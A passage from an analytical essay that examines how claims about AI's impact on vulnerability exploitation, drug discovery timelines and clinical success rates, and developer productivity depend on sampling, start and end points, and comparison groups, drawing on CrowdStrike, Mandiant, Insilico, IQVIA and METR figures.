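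A small number of very late attacks kept the mean high. Metrick and colleagues mention flaws numbered in 2010 and 2012 that attackers were first seen using in 2019. In a sample of 60, one flaw exploited nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to the mean. Their sample included any flaw that was either exploited or newly numbered in the period. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), written for Google, describes a sample of 138 flaws that were all disclosed in 2023, so a nine-year delay was impossible. If Mandiant's 63-day mean comes from a sample chosen the way Metrick and colleagues chose theirs, part of the fall to 5 days is due to the change in sampling.

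The mix of flaws also changed, with zero-days rising from 62% of Mandiant's exploited flaws in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. If attackers exploited zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and other flaws an average of 60 days after it, this shift alone would lower the overall mean from about 10 days after the patch to 4, even if neither kind of attack became faster. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* points out that companies had become better at detecting zero-days, so some of the shift may come from better records.

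Attackers also did get somewhat faster. Before 2023, they first used at least a quarter of exploited flaws more than six months after disclosure. Of the 41 flaws from 2023 that they first exploited after a patch, only two took that long. But there had also been less time for late attacks on the 2023 flaws.

### From 745 days to 44

*N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from the security firm Flashpoint, reports a far larger drop in the average time to exploit, from 745 days in 2020 to 518, 405, 296, 115 and then 44 days in 2025. Flashpoint counts from the flaw's public disclosure instead of from the patch, but the two are usually close together. The average gap was nine days in Metrick and colleagues' sample, so the choice of starting point can't explain a difference of hundreds of days.

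A more likely reason is that recent flaws have had less time to be exploited, which makes the average delay between disclosure and exploitation appear to fall even if attackers' habits never change. Suppose that, of the flaws disclosed in any year, attackers exploit 50 immediately and another 10 in each of the next five years. An analyst looking back from the end of 2025 would see all 100 exploited flaws from 2020, with a mean delay of a year and a half. For 2024, the analyst would see only 60, with a mean delay of two months, and for 2025 only the 50 exploited immediately, with a mean delay of zero.

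Flashpoint does not explain how it assigns flaws to years, so the size of this bias in its figures is unknown. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* groups flaws by the year in their CVE number (from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard public list of flaws). Its median falls from 771 days for 2018 to zero for 2025. When the project audited its figures in May 2026, attackers had had more than seven years to make a first attack on the 2018 flaws, but at most 16 months for those from 2025.

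Grouping flaws by the date of the attack gives a very different result. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, includes every flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in a given period, however old the flaw is. Its median delay for 2025 is 120 days. Zero Day Clock gets zero for the same year, although it draws heavily on VulnCheck's catalogue.

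Exploitation dates in the early years of such series can also be too late. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, one of Zero Day Clock's sources, opened only in November 2021. A flaw that attackers used in 2018 could therefore be dated more than three years late, though the project uses another database to reduce the problem. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), whose author works on Flashpoint's database, adds that a CVE record often appears after the flaw has become public, so an attack between the two looks like a zero-day. Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while Flashpoint's database counted 89.

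In *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, Gerlach (2026) accepts that recent averages are biased downward but argues that this bias can't push an average below zero. That is true of a single flaw's delay, but a mean can fall below zero when later attacks haven't happened yet. If attackers exploit two flaws 10 days before disclosure and a third 100 days after it, the mean delay is 27 days. Until the third attack happens, the mean is −10 days.

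Survival analysis handles unfinished waiting times by keeping a case in the data as "not yet" instead of dropping it. Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* recommends it for security data and prefers the resulting medians to means, because a few very long delays dominate a mean. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that, for 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, the code appeared a median of 2 days after the flaw, but the mean was 91 days. Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker’s First-Mover Advantage* found a median of 5.5 days for flaws from late 2017. These figures measure when code became available, not when attackers used it, but they show that a typical exploit appeared within a week even before AI could write one, which left little time for AI to save.

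### CrowdStrike's breakout time

CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting and stopping intrusions, measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to others on the same network. This "breakout time" averaged 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024. CrowdStrike (2026) reported 29 minutes for 2025, called it a 65% increase in speed and credited AI.

The fall in breakout time from 48 minutes to 29 is both "65% faster" and "40% less time". Attackers were 1.65 times as fast (48/29) and took 60% of the time (29/48). A reader who takes "65% faster" to mean 65% less time will expect a breakout time of 17 minutes.

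Breakout time fell by about 21% a year between 2021 and 2024. Extending the trend to 2025 gives 38 minutes at that rate, or 31 minutes if the decline is linear. Measured against those baselines, criminals in 2025 were 1.3x or 1.08x as fast as expected, not 1.65x. Attackers already had chatbots in 2023 and 2024, so AI may have contributed to the trend. But the average had already halved by 2024, and CrowdStrike's explanation for 2025 would also have to account for that earlier fall.

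The average can also change because the mix of intrusions changes. Suppose one group of criminals always takes 20 minutes and another always takes 80. If the fast group carries out 53% of the intrusions, the average is 48 minutes. If its share rises to 85%, the average falls to 29, even though neither group has become faster. Better defences could also lower the average, because slow intruders are the easiest to stop, and an intrusion stopped early has no breakout time. CrowdStrike also announced a fastest-ever breakout of 27 seconds, but such a record can only fall over time.

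CrowdStrike sells protection against fast attacks, so it has an interest in showing that attacks are fast. Its 29-minute figure may still be right, but that interest is a reason to ask how fast criminals who used AI were compared with those who didn't in the same year. CrowdStrike's announcement left out that comparison.

The same announcement reports an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", without defining the term or giving the number of attacks. The label applies to the attacker, so an attack by a labelled group may count even if it didn't involve AI. Suppose 100 groups each carry out 10 attacks every year. If analysts label 10 groups AI-enabled one year and 19 the next, attacks by AI-enabled groups rise by 90% while the total stays at 1,000. The number of labelled groups probably did grow, since more groups started using chatbots in 2025 and investigators had more reason to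 look for signs of chatbot use. One North Korean group that CrowdStrike cites as an example of AI use more than doubled its activity that year, which would have raised the count even if AI didn't cause the increase.

AI-generated code can inflate counts of exploits. VulnCheck recorded 16.5% more same-year exploits in 2025, but much of the growth came from such code, some of which did not work.

### Zero-days and dwell time

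If AI had transformed attacks by 2025, the number of zero-days would probably have risen, because finding an unknown flaw takes rare skill. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's counts, which have stayed between 60 and 100 a year. Dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, has not fallen steadily either.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
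|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days exploited (Google) | 63 | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Median dwell time in days (Mandiant) | 16 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Google revises its counts as investigators uncover old attacks. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave a total of 97 for 2023, which rose to 98 a year later and is now 100. The count for 2024 has risen from 75 to 78, so 2025's first count of 90 should be compared with 2024's first count of 75. The increase of 20% is noticeable but well within the usual variation from year to year. There were also fewer zero-days in 2025 than in 2023, while Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 12 days, so an increase in zero-days can't explain that fall.

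The rise in dwell time doesn't show that attackers slowed down. Mandiant named ransomware as one reason for the earlier drop, and ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand payment. In 2025, long espionage operations and North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities, each with a median dwell time of 122 days, pushed the overall median up. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also reports signs that attackers have become better at hiding. A longer dwell time may therefore be a success for attackers, and AI could in principle contribute to it.

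The largest proportional speedup in Mandiant's report is in how quickly one criminal group hands access to another after breaking in. The median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a factor of at least 1,300. Kutscher attributes this to the first group increasingly installing the second group's software during the break-in, rather than as a later step. Such handovers occurred in only 9% of investigations. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames human and systemic failures for the vast majority of them.

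### The flood of recorded flaws in 2026

*Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026, new CVE records were running more than 46% above the year's forecast from FIRST, an international association of security teams. A published forecast is a good baseline because nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. FIRST's forecasters attribute the excess both to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in how organisations report flaws. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

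Garrity found 45% more recorded flaws in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws with first evidence of exploitation. The exploited share fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. Attackers exploited about 200 of the new flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). This count is one of the better measures of speed available because it tracks old and new flaws for nearly the same length of time.

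One of Garrity's measures did show faster exploitation, with the median delay from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days to 80. But a large increase in new records lowers the typical age of all recorded flaws, which lowers the median age of the exploited ones even if attackers choose among them exactly as before. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

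Project Glasswing shows how much a count of software flaws depends on the stage counted, from discovery to repair. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a later VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The gap is partly a backlog, since maintainers have to check and repair each flaw. But users are safer only once they install the repairs, so 217 is a better starting figure than 23,019 for judging how much safer they are.

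### The case for an AI effect in 2026

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and extended the straight-line trend in AI models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. The baseline is the progress of earlier AI models, so the seven months is a jump on top of an already rapid rise, and a straight line may not be the right shape for that rise. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

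Epoch AI is less sure about the discovery of software flaws. Records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

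Despite those doubts, there is a good case that AI increased the discovery of software flaws. The number of recorded flaws rose above an earlier forecast, the timing fits, and AI tools were demonstrably finding flaws in widely used software. VulnCheck, which is sceptical of much of the publicity, attributes most of the surge to AI.

The case for an effect on attacks is weaker but may be growing. Clubic reported in November that the share of flaws exploited was still near 1.4%, but because the total number of flaws had doubled, a steady share means many more exploited flaws. If the share applies to the whole year so far, attackers had begun exploiting about 1,400 flaws by mid-November, against 884 in all of 2025. This rough estimate, based on a rounded percentage, would imply a much faster rise since July than the 10% of the first half. Evidence of exploitation also tends to surface months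 or years after a flaw is published, so the first-half figures may still go up. A fairer test of whether attackers have sped up would be to compare the number of flaws from the second half of 2026 that they exploited within 31 days with the steady 200 or so of earlier periods.

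## Start points, end points and comparison groups: drug discovery

A new medicine can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years to develop, according to figures that Bilodeau (2026) repeats in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Companies that design drugs with AI say they can shorten that time and that fewer of their drugs fail in trials. They usually support both claims by comparing themselves with an industry average, and most of the problems with these comparisons come from what that average covers.

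### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts from a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a "hit", a molecule that affects the target, and turn it into a "lead", a version promising enough to develop further. They then adjust the lead until they can nominate a candidate for safety tests in animals. If those go well, the drug enters three phases of human trials and then goes to a regulator. *Some challenges and opportunities for AI in preclinical drug discovery* (2025), a slide deck from a drug-design company, lists much the same stages but begins earlier, with the disease and the search for a target.

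In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a model of this process, using industry benchmarks and Lilly's own data. Several of the "conventional" figures in claims about AI match figures in the model.

| Stage | What it ends with | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | A molecule that affects the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Hit to lead | A molecule worth optimising | 1.5 | 75% |
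| Lead optimisation | A candidate | 2.0 | 85% |
| Preclinical | Readiness for human trials | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I | Evidence on safety and dose | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | Early evidence that the drug works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | Evidence from large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Submission | Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages add up to 13.5 years. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives about 4%, so a company has to start about 24 projects for each drug it launches.

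Suppose AI cuts the first three stages from 4.5 years to one year and changes nothing else. The speedup for the same project is 4.5x if the end point is the candidate, 2.75x if it is the first human trial (5.5 years against 2), and 1.35x if it is approval (13.5 years against 10), as Amdahl's law would predict.

Changing the start point has a similar effect. A team that begins with hits from the published literature has skipped the first stage, so the fair comparison is with 3.5 years, not 4.5. The model's timeline also starts only after someone has chosen the target, so it leaves out the years of biological research behind that choice.

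### The 46-day molecule

The best-known early claim comes from a press release, Insilico Medicine's *Novel Molecules Designed by Artificial Intelligence in 21 Days* (2019). Insilico had set its AI system a "timed challenge" to find molecules that block DDR1, a protein implicated in fibrosis (the scarring of tissue). The system generated 30,000 structures, from which the team chose six. Chemists had made all six by day 35, and the team had finished the laboratory tests by day 46. Four were active, two of them strongly. The team gave the best one to mice to see how long it stayed in the blood, but did not test whether it treated a disease.

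Drug Target Review's *AI designed, synthesised and validated new drug in 46 days* repeated the team's statement that this was 15 times faster than a typical drug company's efficient process, which implies a baseline of a little under two years. Technology Networks' *Novel Drug Candidate Designed, Synthesized and Validated in 46 Days Using AI* compared the 46 days with a typical two to three years for going from hit to lead, which gives a ratio of 16 to 24. In the Lilly model, that stage takes only a year and a half, which gives a ratio of 12. But Insilico's 46 days also included the search for hits, and adding that stage raises the model's total to 2.5 years and the ratio to 20.

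The end points are harder to match. The conventional figures are for projects that end with a lead good enough to justify two more years of work. Insilico's researchers acknowledged that their molecules might still need improvement, for example in how well they avoided other proteins. Headlines called the result a "new drug" or a "drug candidate", both of which are later stages than a lead.

DDR1 was also a convenient target. BiopharmaTrend's *It's Been a Decade of AI in the Drug Discovery Race* calls it well known, and other researchers had published at least eight chemical families of DDR1 blockers since 2013. Insilico trained its system partly on known DDR1 blockers. In the press release, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, spoke of success against "simpler targets", whereas an industry average also includes difficult ones.

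Walters and Murcko (2020), in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*, raised the more damaging objection that the best of the six molecules closely resembled ponatinib, a marketed leukaemia drug that also blocks DDR1. In a notebook, *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics*, Walters had shown how to find the match by searching a public database for drugs similar to Insilico's molecule. Both critics had ties to Relay Therapeutics, another company that uses computers to design drugs, but anyone can repeat the search.

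Insilico later replied, in *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform*, that the molecule may have been similar to ponatinib but was new, and therefore patentable. That is a good answer to the charge of copying, but it doesn't support the claimed speedup, which depends on how long people would have needed to find the same molecule without the AI. A chemist who started from ponatinib and changed one part of it would probably have needed less than two years. Software had also been automating such changes for years. Walters and Murcko cite Drug Guru, a program from 2006 that applied chemists' standard rules to a starting molecule and suggested variants.

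### Twelve months against four and a half years

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, announced that DSP-1181, a drug designed with AI to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, was about to enter Phase I trials. The companies said that the research phase had taken less than 12 months, compared with an average of 4.5 years using conventional methods.

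The first three stages of the Lilly model add up to exactly 4.5 years, which is probably where the figure came from. If so, this comparison covers roughly the same stages on both sides and is better constructed than the one for DDR1. Some news reports then misstated the comparison by giving 12 months as the time needed to reach human trials, a period that also includes the animal safety tests.

The targets still don't match. DSP-1181 acts on a serotonin receptor that chemists had studied for decades, and Sumitomo had sold tandospirone, an anxiety drug that acts on the same receptor, in Japan since 1996. A better baseline would be how long Sumitomo's chemists took on their last few projects with familiar receptors, but the companies didn't publish that. They also compared an average with a single project, and they had a strong incentive to announce a project that went fast.

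Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 in 2022, after the Phase I trial did not meet its criteria. One failure is weak evidence about AI, since nearly half of all drugs fail in Phase I in the Lilly model. But the three and a half years saved in the laboratory did not get a treatment to patients sooner.

### Insilico's 22 candidates

An average over many projects doesn't depend on one lucky case. Insilico reported that the 22 candidates it nominated between 2021 and 2024 took an average of about 13 months from the start of the project. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives 12 to 18 months, against a typical 2.5 to 4 years that it attributes to ICON, a company that runs trials for drug makers. *100 AI-generated molecules are worth a 1,000,000 molecule high-throughput screen*, by Insilico's competitor Variational AI, uses 3.5 years for the two stages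 from hit to candidate, as the Lilly model does.

| Conventional figure | Years | Speedup at 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| ICON, low end | 2.5 | 2.3x |
| Hit to candidate | 3.5 | 3.2x |
| ICON, high end | 4.0 | 3.7x |
| Target to candidate | 4.5 | 4.2x |

ICON's figure comes from a survey, so it probably mixes companies that measure from different starting points. Other companies had also pursued most of the targets that Insilico has disclosed, which is a reason to use the lower rows. Insilico also buys much of its chemistry from contract laboratories in China, which work fast for customers that don't use AI too. A company of the same size that used the same laboratories on similar targets would be a much better comparison than a global average. Still, 22 candidates at this pace is a respectable record, and it is hard to get the speedup below 2x using any of the published figures.

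Both averages leave out failed projects, because only a project that produced a candidate has a time to candidate. In the Lilly model, about half of projects fail before that point, and when the time spent on them is included, each candidate takes about 6.7 project-years instead of 4.5. The saving could be larger than the 13-month figure suggests if AI lets a company abandon bad projects early, or much smaller if the company gets its fast average by dropping any project that takes too long. To tell which is the case, readers would need Insilico to publish how many projects it started and how much time it spent on those that produced no candidate.

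A young pipeline also looks faster than it is because its slow projects haven't finished yet. The 13-month average excludes any Insilico project that was still looking for a candidate at the end of 2024.

### Fast projects without AI design

Conventional drug discovery is sometimes very fast. Pfizer's chemists designed nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the Covid-19 pill Paxlovid, by hand from the known structure of a viral protein, working from an earlier Pfizer compound. They first made it in July 2020. Volunteers took it in February 2021, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use that December, 17 months after the first batch.

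That earlier compound dates from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, when Pfizer looked for a drug against a very similar virus. So nirmatrelvir took either 17 months or 18 years, depending on the start point. Anyone who discounts Insilico's speed because its compound resembles ponatinib should also discount Pfizer's because of this earlier compound. Pfizer was also working in an emergency, with a nearly unlimited budget and regulators who gave the drug priority.

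Cancer drugs can move quickly through trials in ordinary times. AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib went from its first dose in a patient to American approval in about two years and eight months, between 2013 and 2015. It helped that the drug targeted patients with one mutation, whose tumours shrank visibly.

An average of 4.5 years to a candidate can include a good number of projects that take one year. If a company runs two projects that take a year each and eight that take 5.4 years, its average is about 4.5. A rival that takes on only the easy, one-year projects will be 4.5 times as fast with the same methods. An AI company needs to show that it beats the fast conventional projects on similar targets, or that it can be fast on projects where others are slow.

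### Success in Phase I and Phase II

A drug that fails wastes years no matter how quickly it was designed, so success rates matter at least as much as timelines. The first widely quoted figures came from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which reported that molecules from companies built around AI had succeeded in Phase I 80–90% of the time, compared with 40–65% historically, and in Phase II about 40% of the time.

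The counts behind these percentages are small. By December 2023, 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase I had succeeded (87.5%), with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 96% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded (interval 17% to 69%). The Phase II result is therefore compatible with AI drugs having anywhere from half to twice the industry's success rate.

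| Source of the rate | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules, to December 2023 | 87.5% | 40% |
| Lilly model, 2010 | 54% | 34% |
| PitchBook, as BioSpace reports it | 40–65% | 29% |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | about 70% | about 33% |

The Phase I result is above the historical range of 40–65%, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 65%, 21 or more successes out of 24 would occur only about once in 75 tries. If it were 70%, the FDA's general figure, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes, that would occur about once in 24 tries, which is still suggestive but considerably weaker evidence.

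Whether AI-discovered drugs appear to do better than others in Phase II depends on the baseline. Jayatunga and colleagues called the drugs' 40% success rate comparable to historical averages. The data company PitchBook compared the same 40% with an average of 29% and presented it as better than the industry. Insilico's own researchers took the first view in their 2025 paper on rentosertib, the company's most advanced drug. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that follows the field, quotes them as saying that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II at similar levels to others.

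In Phase I, doctors give the drug to 20 to 100 people to learn whether it is safe and at what dose. A molecule that the body absorbs well and tolerates will usually pass, even if it does nothing for the disease. Jayatunga and colleagues rightly limited their conclusion to AI being good at designing or identifying molecules with drug-like properties. Whether the drug works depends mostly on the target, and a well-designed molecule aimed at the wrong protein will fail in Phase II.

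### Failures missing from the count

Analysts usually compile lists of AI-discovered drugs from company websites, press releases and trial registries. A private company may not announce that it has stopped work on a drug, and it may take a long time to report bad trial results, while good results come out promptly. So at any cut-off date, the drugs with known outcomes are likely to include too many successes.

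If six more AI-discovered molecules had failed in Phase I by the end of 2023 without appearing on the list, the success rate would have been 21 out of 30, or 70%, the same as the FDA's figure. There is no evidence that six such failures exist, and conventional drugs can also fail without being reported. But historical averages usually come from large commercial databases whose staff follow up on projects that stop reporting progress, while the early AI figures came from a short list of companies that advertised their use of AI.

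Some publicly reported failures came after Jayatunga and colleagues' cut-off. Bilodeau mentions VRG50635, an AI-identified candidate from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger halted its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths that the company linked to the treatment. Bilodeau warns that the advantage in Phase I might not last into later testing.

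### A comparison group of similar firms

In 2026 the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a large health-data and trials company, published a better comparison. It compared AI-enabled drug programmes at small biotech companies with programmes without AI at companies of the same kind and size. Roland (2026) reports the results in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Over the latest three-year window, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I. In Phase II they did about as well as the comparison group. Too few had completed Phase III for a useful comparison.

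Matching on size and period removes some serious distortions. A large company with fifty drugs in trials can drop one that looks mediocre after Phase I. A start-up with a single drug has to continue or close, so it will move the same mediocre drug into Phase II, which counts as a Phase I success. Because AI companies are mostly small, comparing them with the whole industry attributes some of that difference in behaviour to AI. Using the same three years for both groups also excludes the effects of changes in regulation, funding and trial methods since the period covered by the older averages.

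Roland calls the Phase I result a substantial advantage over comparable programmes, but IQVIA's public account does not give the comparison group's success rate, so readers cannot work out the size of the advantage. The AI-enabled programmes' 75% success rate would be 1.5 times that of the other small companies if those companies succeeded 50% of the time, but only 1.15 times if they succeeded 65% of the time. Comparing the 75% with the historical range of 40–65% instead would bring back the problem that the matching was meant to solve.

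Roland argues that if AI merely sped weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, and that didn't happen. If each group starts with 100 drugs, with Phase I success rates of 75% for the AI group and 50% for the other, and 30% of the remaining drugs in each group pass Phase II, then 22 or 23 AI drugs reach Phase III. That is about 50% more than the other group's 15. If the 25 extra AI drugs that passed Phase I had all failed Phase II, the AI group's Phase II success rate would have been 20%.

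The argument is sound but needs more data than a small cohort provides. With 30 AI-enabled drugs in Phase II, a 30% success rate means nine successes and a 20% rate means six, a difference that could easily be luck. Roland describes the cohort as relatively small and adds that success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

### Known targets and the "AI-enabled" label

Matching on company size does not control for the choice of target. Roland says that most of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller share used it to find new targets. Drugs for known targets are more likely to succeed in Phase I because doctors have often already seen the effects of blocking that protein in people.

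A difference in the share of drugs with known targets could alone produce a gap in success rates. Suppose that, with or without AI, drugs for known targets pass Phase I 80% of the time and drugs for new targets 50% of the time. If five-sixths of the AI-enabled programmes have known targets but only half of the comparison programmes do, 75% of the AI group will pass and 65% of the comparison group, a 10-point lead to which AI has contributed nothing. The comparison group may well have had just as many known targets, since small companies without AI also favour lower-risk projects. Unless projects are randomly assigned to use AI, the way to find out whether such differences explain a gap is to compare known targets with known targets, cancer drugs with cancer drugs, and pills with pills.

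IQVIA checked that each programme it classed as AI-enabled had used AI, which is better than relying on companies' claims. But checking requires documents, and companies are more likely to publish a detailed account of how AI helped when the drug has done well, which would make the measured advantage of AI too large. By 2025 many chemists at ordinary companies were also using some machine learning, so "non-AI-enabled" may often mean only that the company hadn't publicised its use of AI. Such hidden use would make the measured advantage too small.

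Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, shows how much depends on which drugs are counted as AI drugs. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with a combination of physics-based simulation and machine learning. If the FDA approves it, many people will call it the first approved AI drug. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that this was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

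Nimbus did that work with software from Schrödinger, the company that halted SGR-2921. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as an AI success should therefore count SGR-2921 as an AI failure. A list that includes zasocitinib but omits SGR-2921 will have a higher success rate, and each choice can be defended on its own. The only protection against this bias is to define which drugs count before the results come in.

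### The drugs closest to approval

As of mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Three were in Phase III or beyond:

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to assess compounds for a known target | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody for a known target | Phase III, results expected from late 2028 |
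| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring) | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase III, results expected in late 2029 |

In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of psoriasis patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Its target, TYK2, was already known, and the FDA approved another TYK2 drug for psoriasis in 2022. Similarly, an approved asthma drug already targets the same protein as GB-0895. These two drugs can be evidence that AI helps make better molecules, but not that it finds better targets.

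Rentosertib is the main test of that. In its Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. The Phase III trial, which began dosing in September 2026, will follow about 320 patients in China for a year.

### Ten years in the clinic

Faster discovery has not yet shortened the wait for new medicines. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer reports that clinical development took a total of 10 years at its 2022 peak, 9.7 in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Development in 2025 therefore took 12% longer than in 2024, 3% longer than in 2023 and as long as in 2022. Because the duration varies this much, a single year's change is poor evidence of AI's effect.

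O'Dwyer writes that productivity nevertheless improved in 2025, but the summary of the report he cites, the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), states that the earlier improvement "was not sustained". The summary is the better guide because it comes from the people who did the analysis. It attributes this to longer trials and longer gaps between them, which grew by three months. By O'Dwyer's figures, recruiting patients also took longer, at 16.3 months compared with 14.9 the year before.

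Part of the increase comes from a change in the mix of trials. Recruitment for cancer trials got faster, but cancer trials made up a larger share of the total, which cancelled out the gain.

The ten-year figure is also a poor test of AI discovery because it starts when a drug enters human trials, which excludes any time saved in finding the molecule. If the figure follows drugs that finished development in 2025, those drugs entered trials around 2015, before companies designed many molecules with AI. The figure does show that AI tools for running trials, such as software that finds suitable patients, had not produced a visible improvement across the industry by 2025.

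A higher success rate could eventually matter more than speed. In the Lilly model, about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. Raising the Phase I success rate from 54% to 75%, with the other phases unchanged, lifts that to 16%, or 1.4 times as many medicines from the same number of candidates. This would increase throughput but not shorten cycle time, because no individual drug would arrive sooner.

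Rentosertib is the most complete case so far for cycle time. Insilico began the project in 2019 and had a candidate within 18 months, by February 2021. One of the trial's lead investigators expects approval three to four years after Phase III starts if all goes well, which would be 2029 or 2030. The whole project would then have taken ten to eleven years, compared with 13.5 in the Lilly model, a speedup of 1.2x to 1.35x. More than eight of those ten to eleven years would come after Insilico had its candidate.

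## Trials with a group that works without AI

Many software tasks take only a few hours, so researchers can randomly assign hundreds of them to be done with or without AI. They are unlikely to do the same with drug programmes, since each takes years and costs millions.

### What a coin flip replaces

Once a developer has fixed a bug with AI, we can't measure how long the same fix would have taken them without it, so the time without AI, T₀, has to come from other tasks. A historical baseline uses earlier work. A randomised trial uses tasks from the same weeks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, so there is no need to extrapolate from a past trend, and chance differences between the two groups of tasks matter less as the number of tasks grows.

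Random assignment doesn't make the people, tasks or tools in a trial typical. In one early experiment, developers with an AI assistant built a very basic web server and showed a 56% speedup. Most software work is very different, and the AI's training data probably included many such servers.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in a much harder setting. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

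Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The forecasts and task list came first because a developer who already knew the result could have split the AI work into smaller tasks, making it look faster. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally.

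The measure was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, tasks done with AI took 19% longer than tasks done without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is a speedup factor of 0.84x.

The raw averages differed by 34%. Judging by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers used those forecasts to correct for this. Even with 246 randomly assigned tasks, chance noticeably affected the uncorrected result. The correction was possible only because METR had collected the forecasts before assigning the tasks.

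The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. The trial measured a 19% increase, so their estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate still, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they couldn't judge how much difference AI made, probably because nobody ever sees the same task done both ways. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

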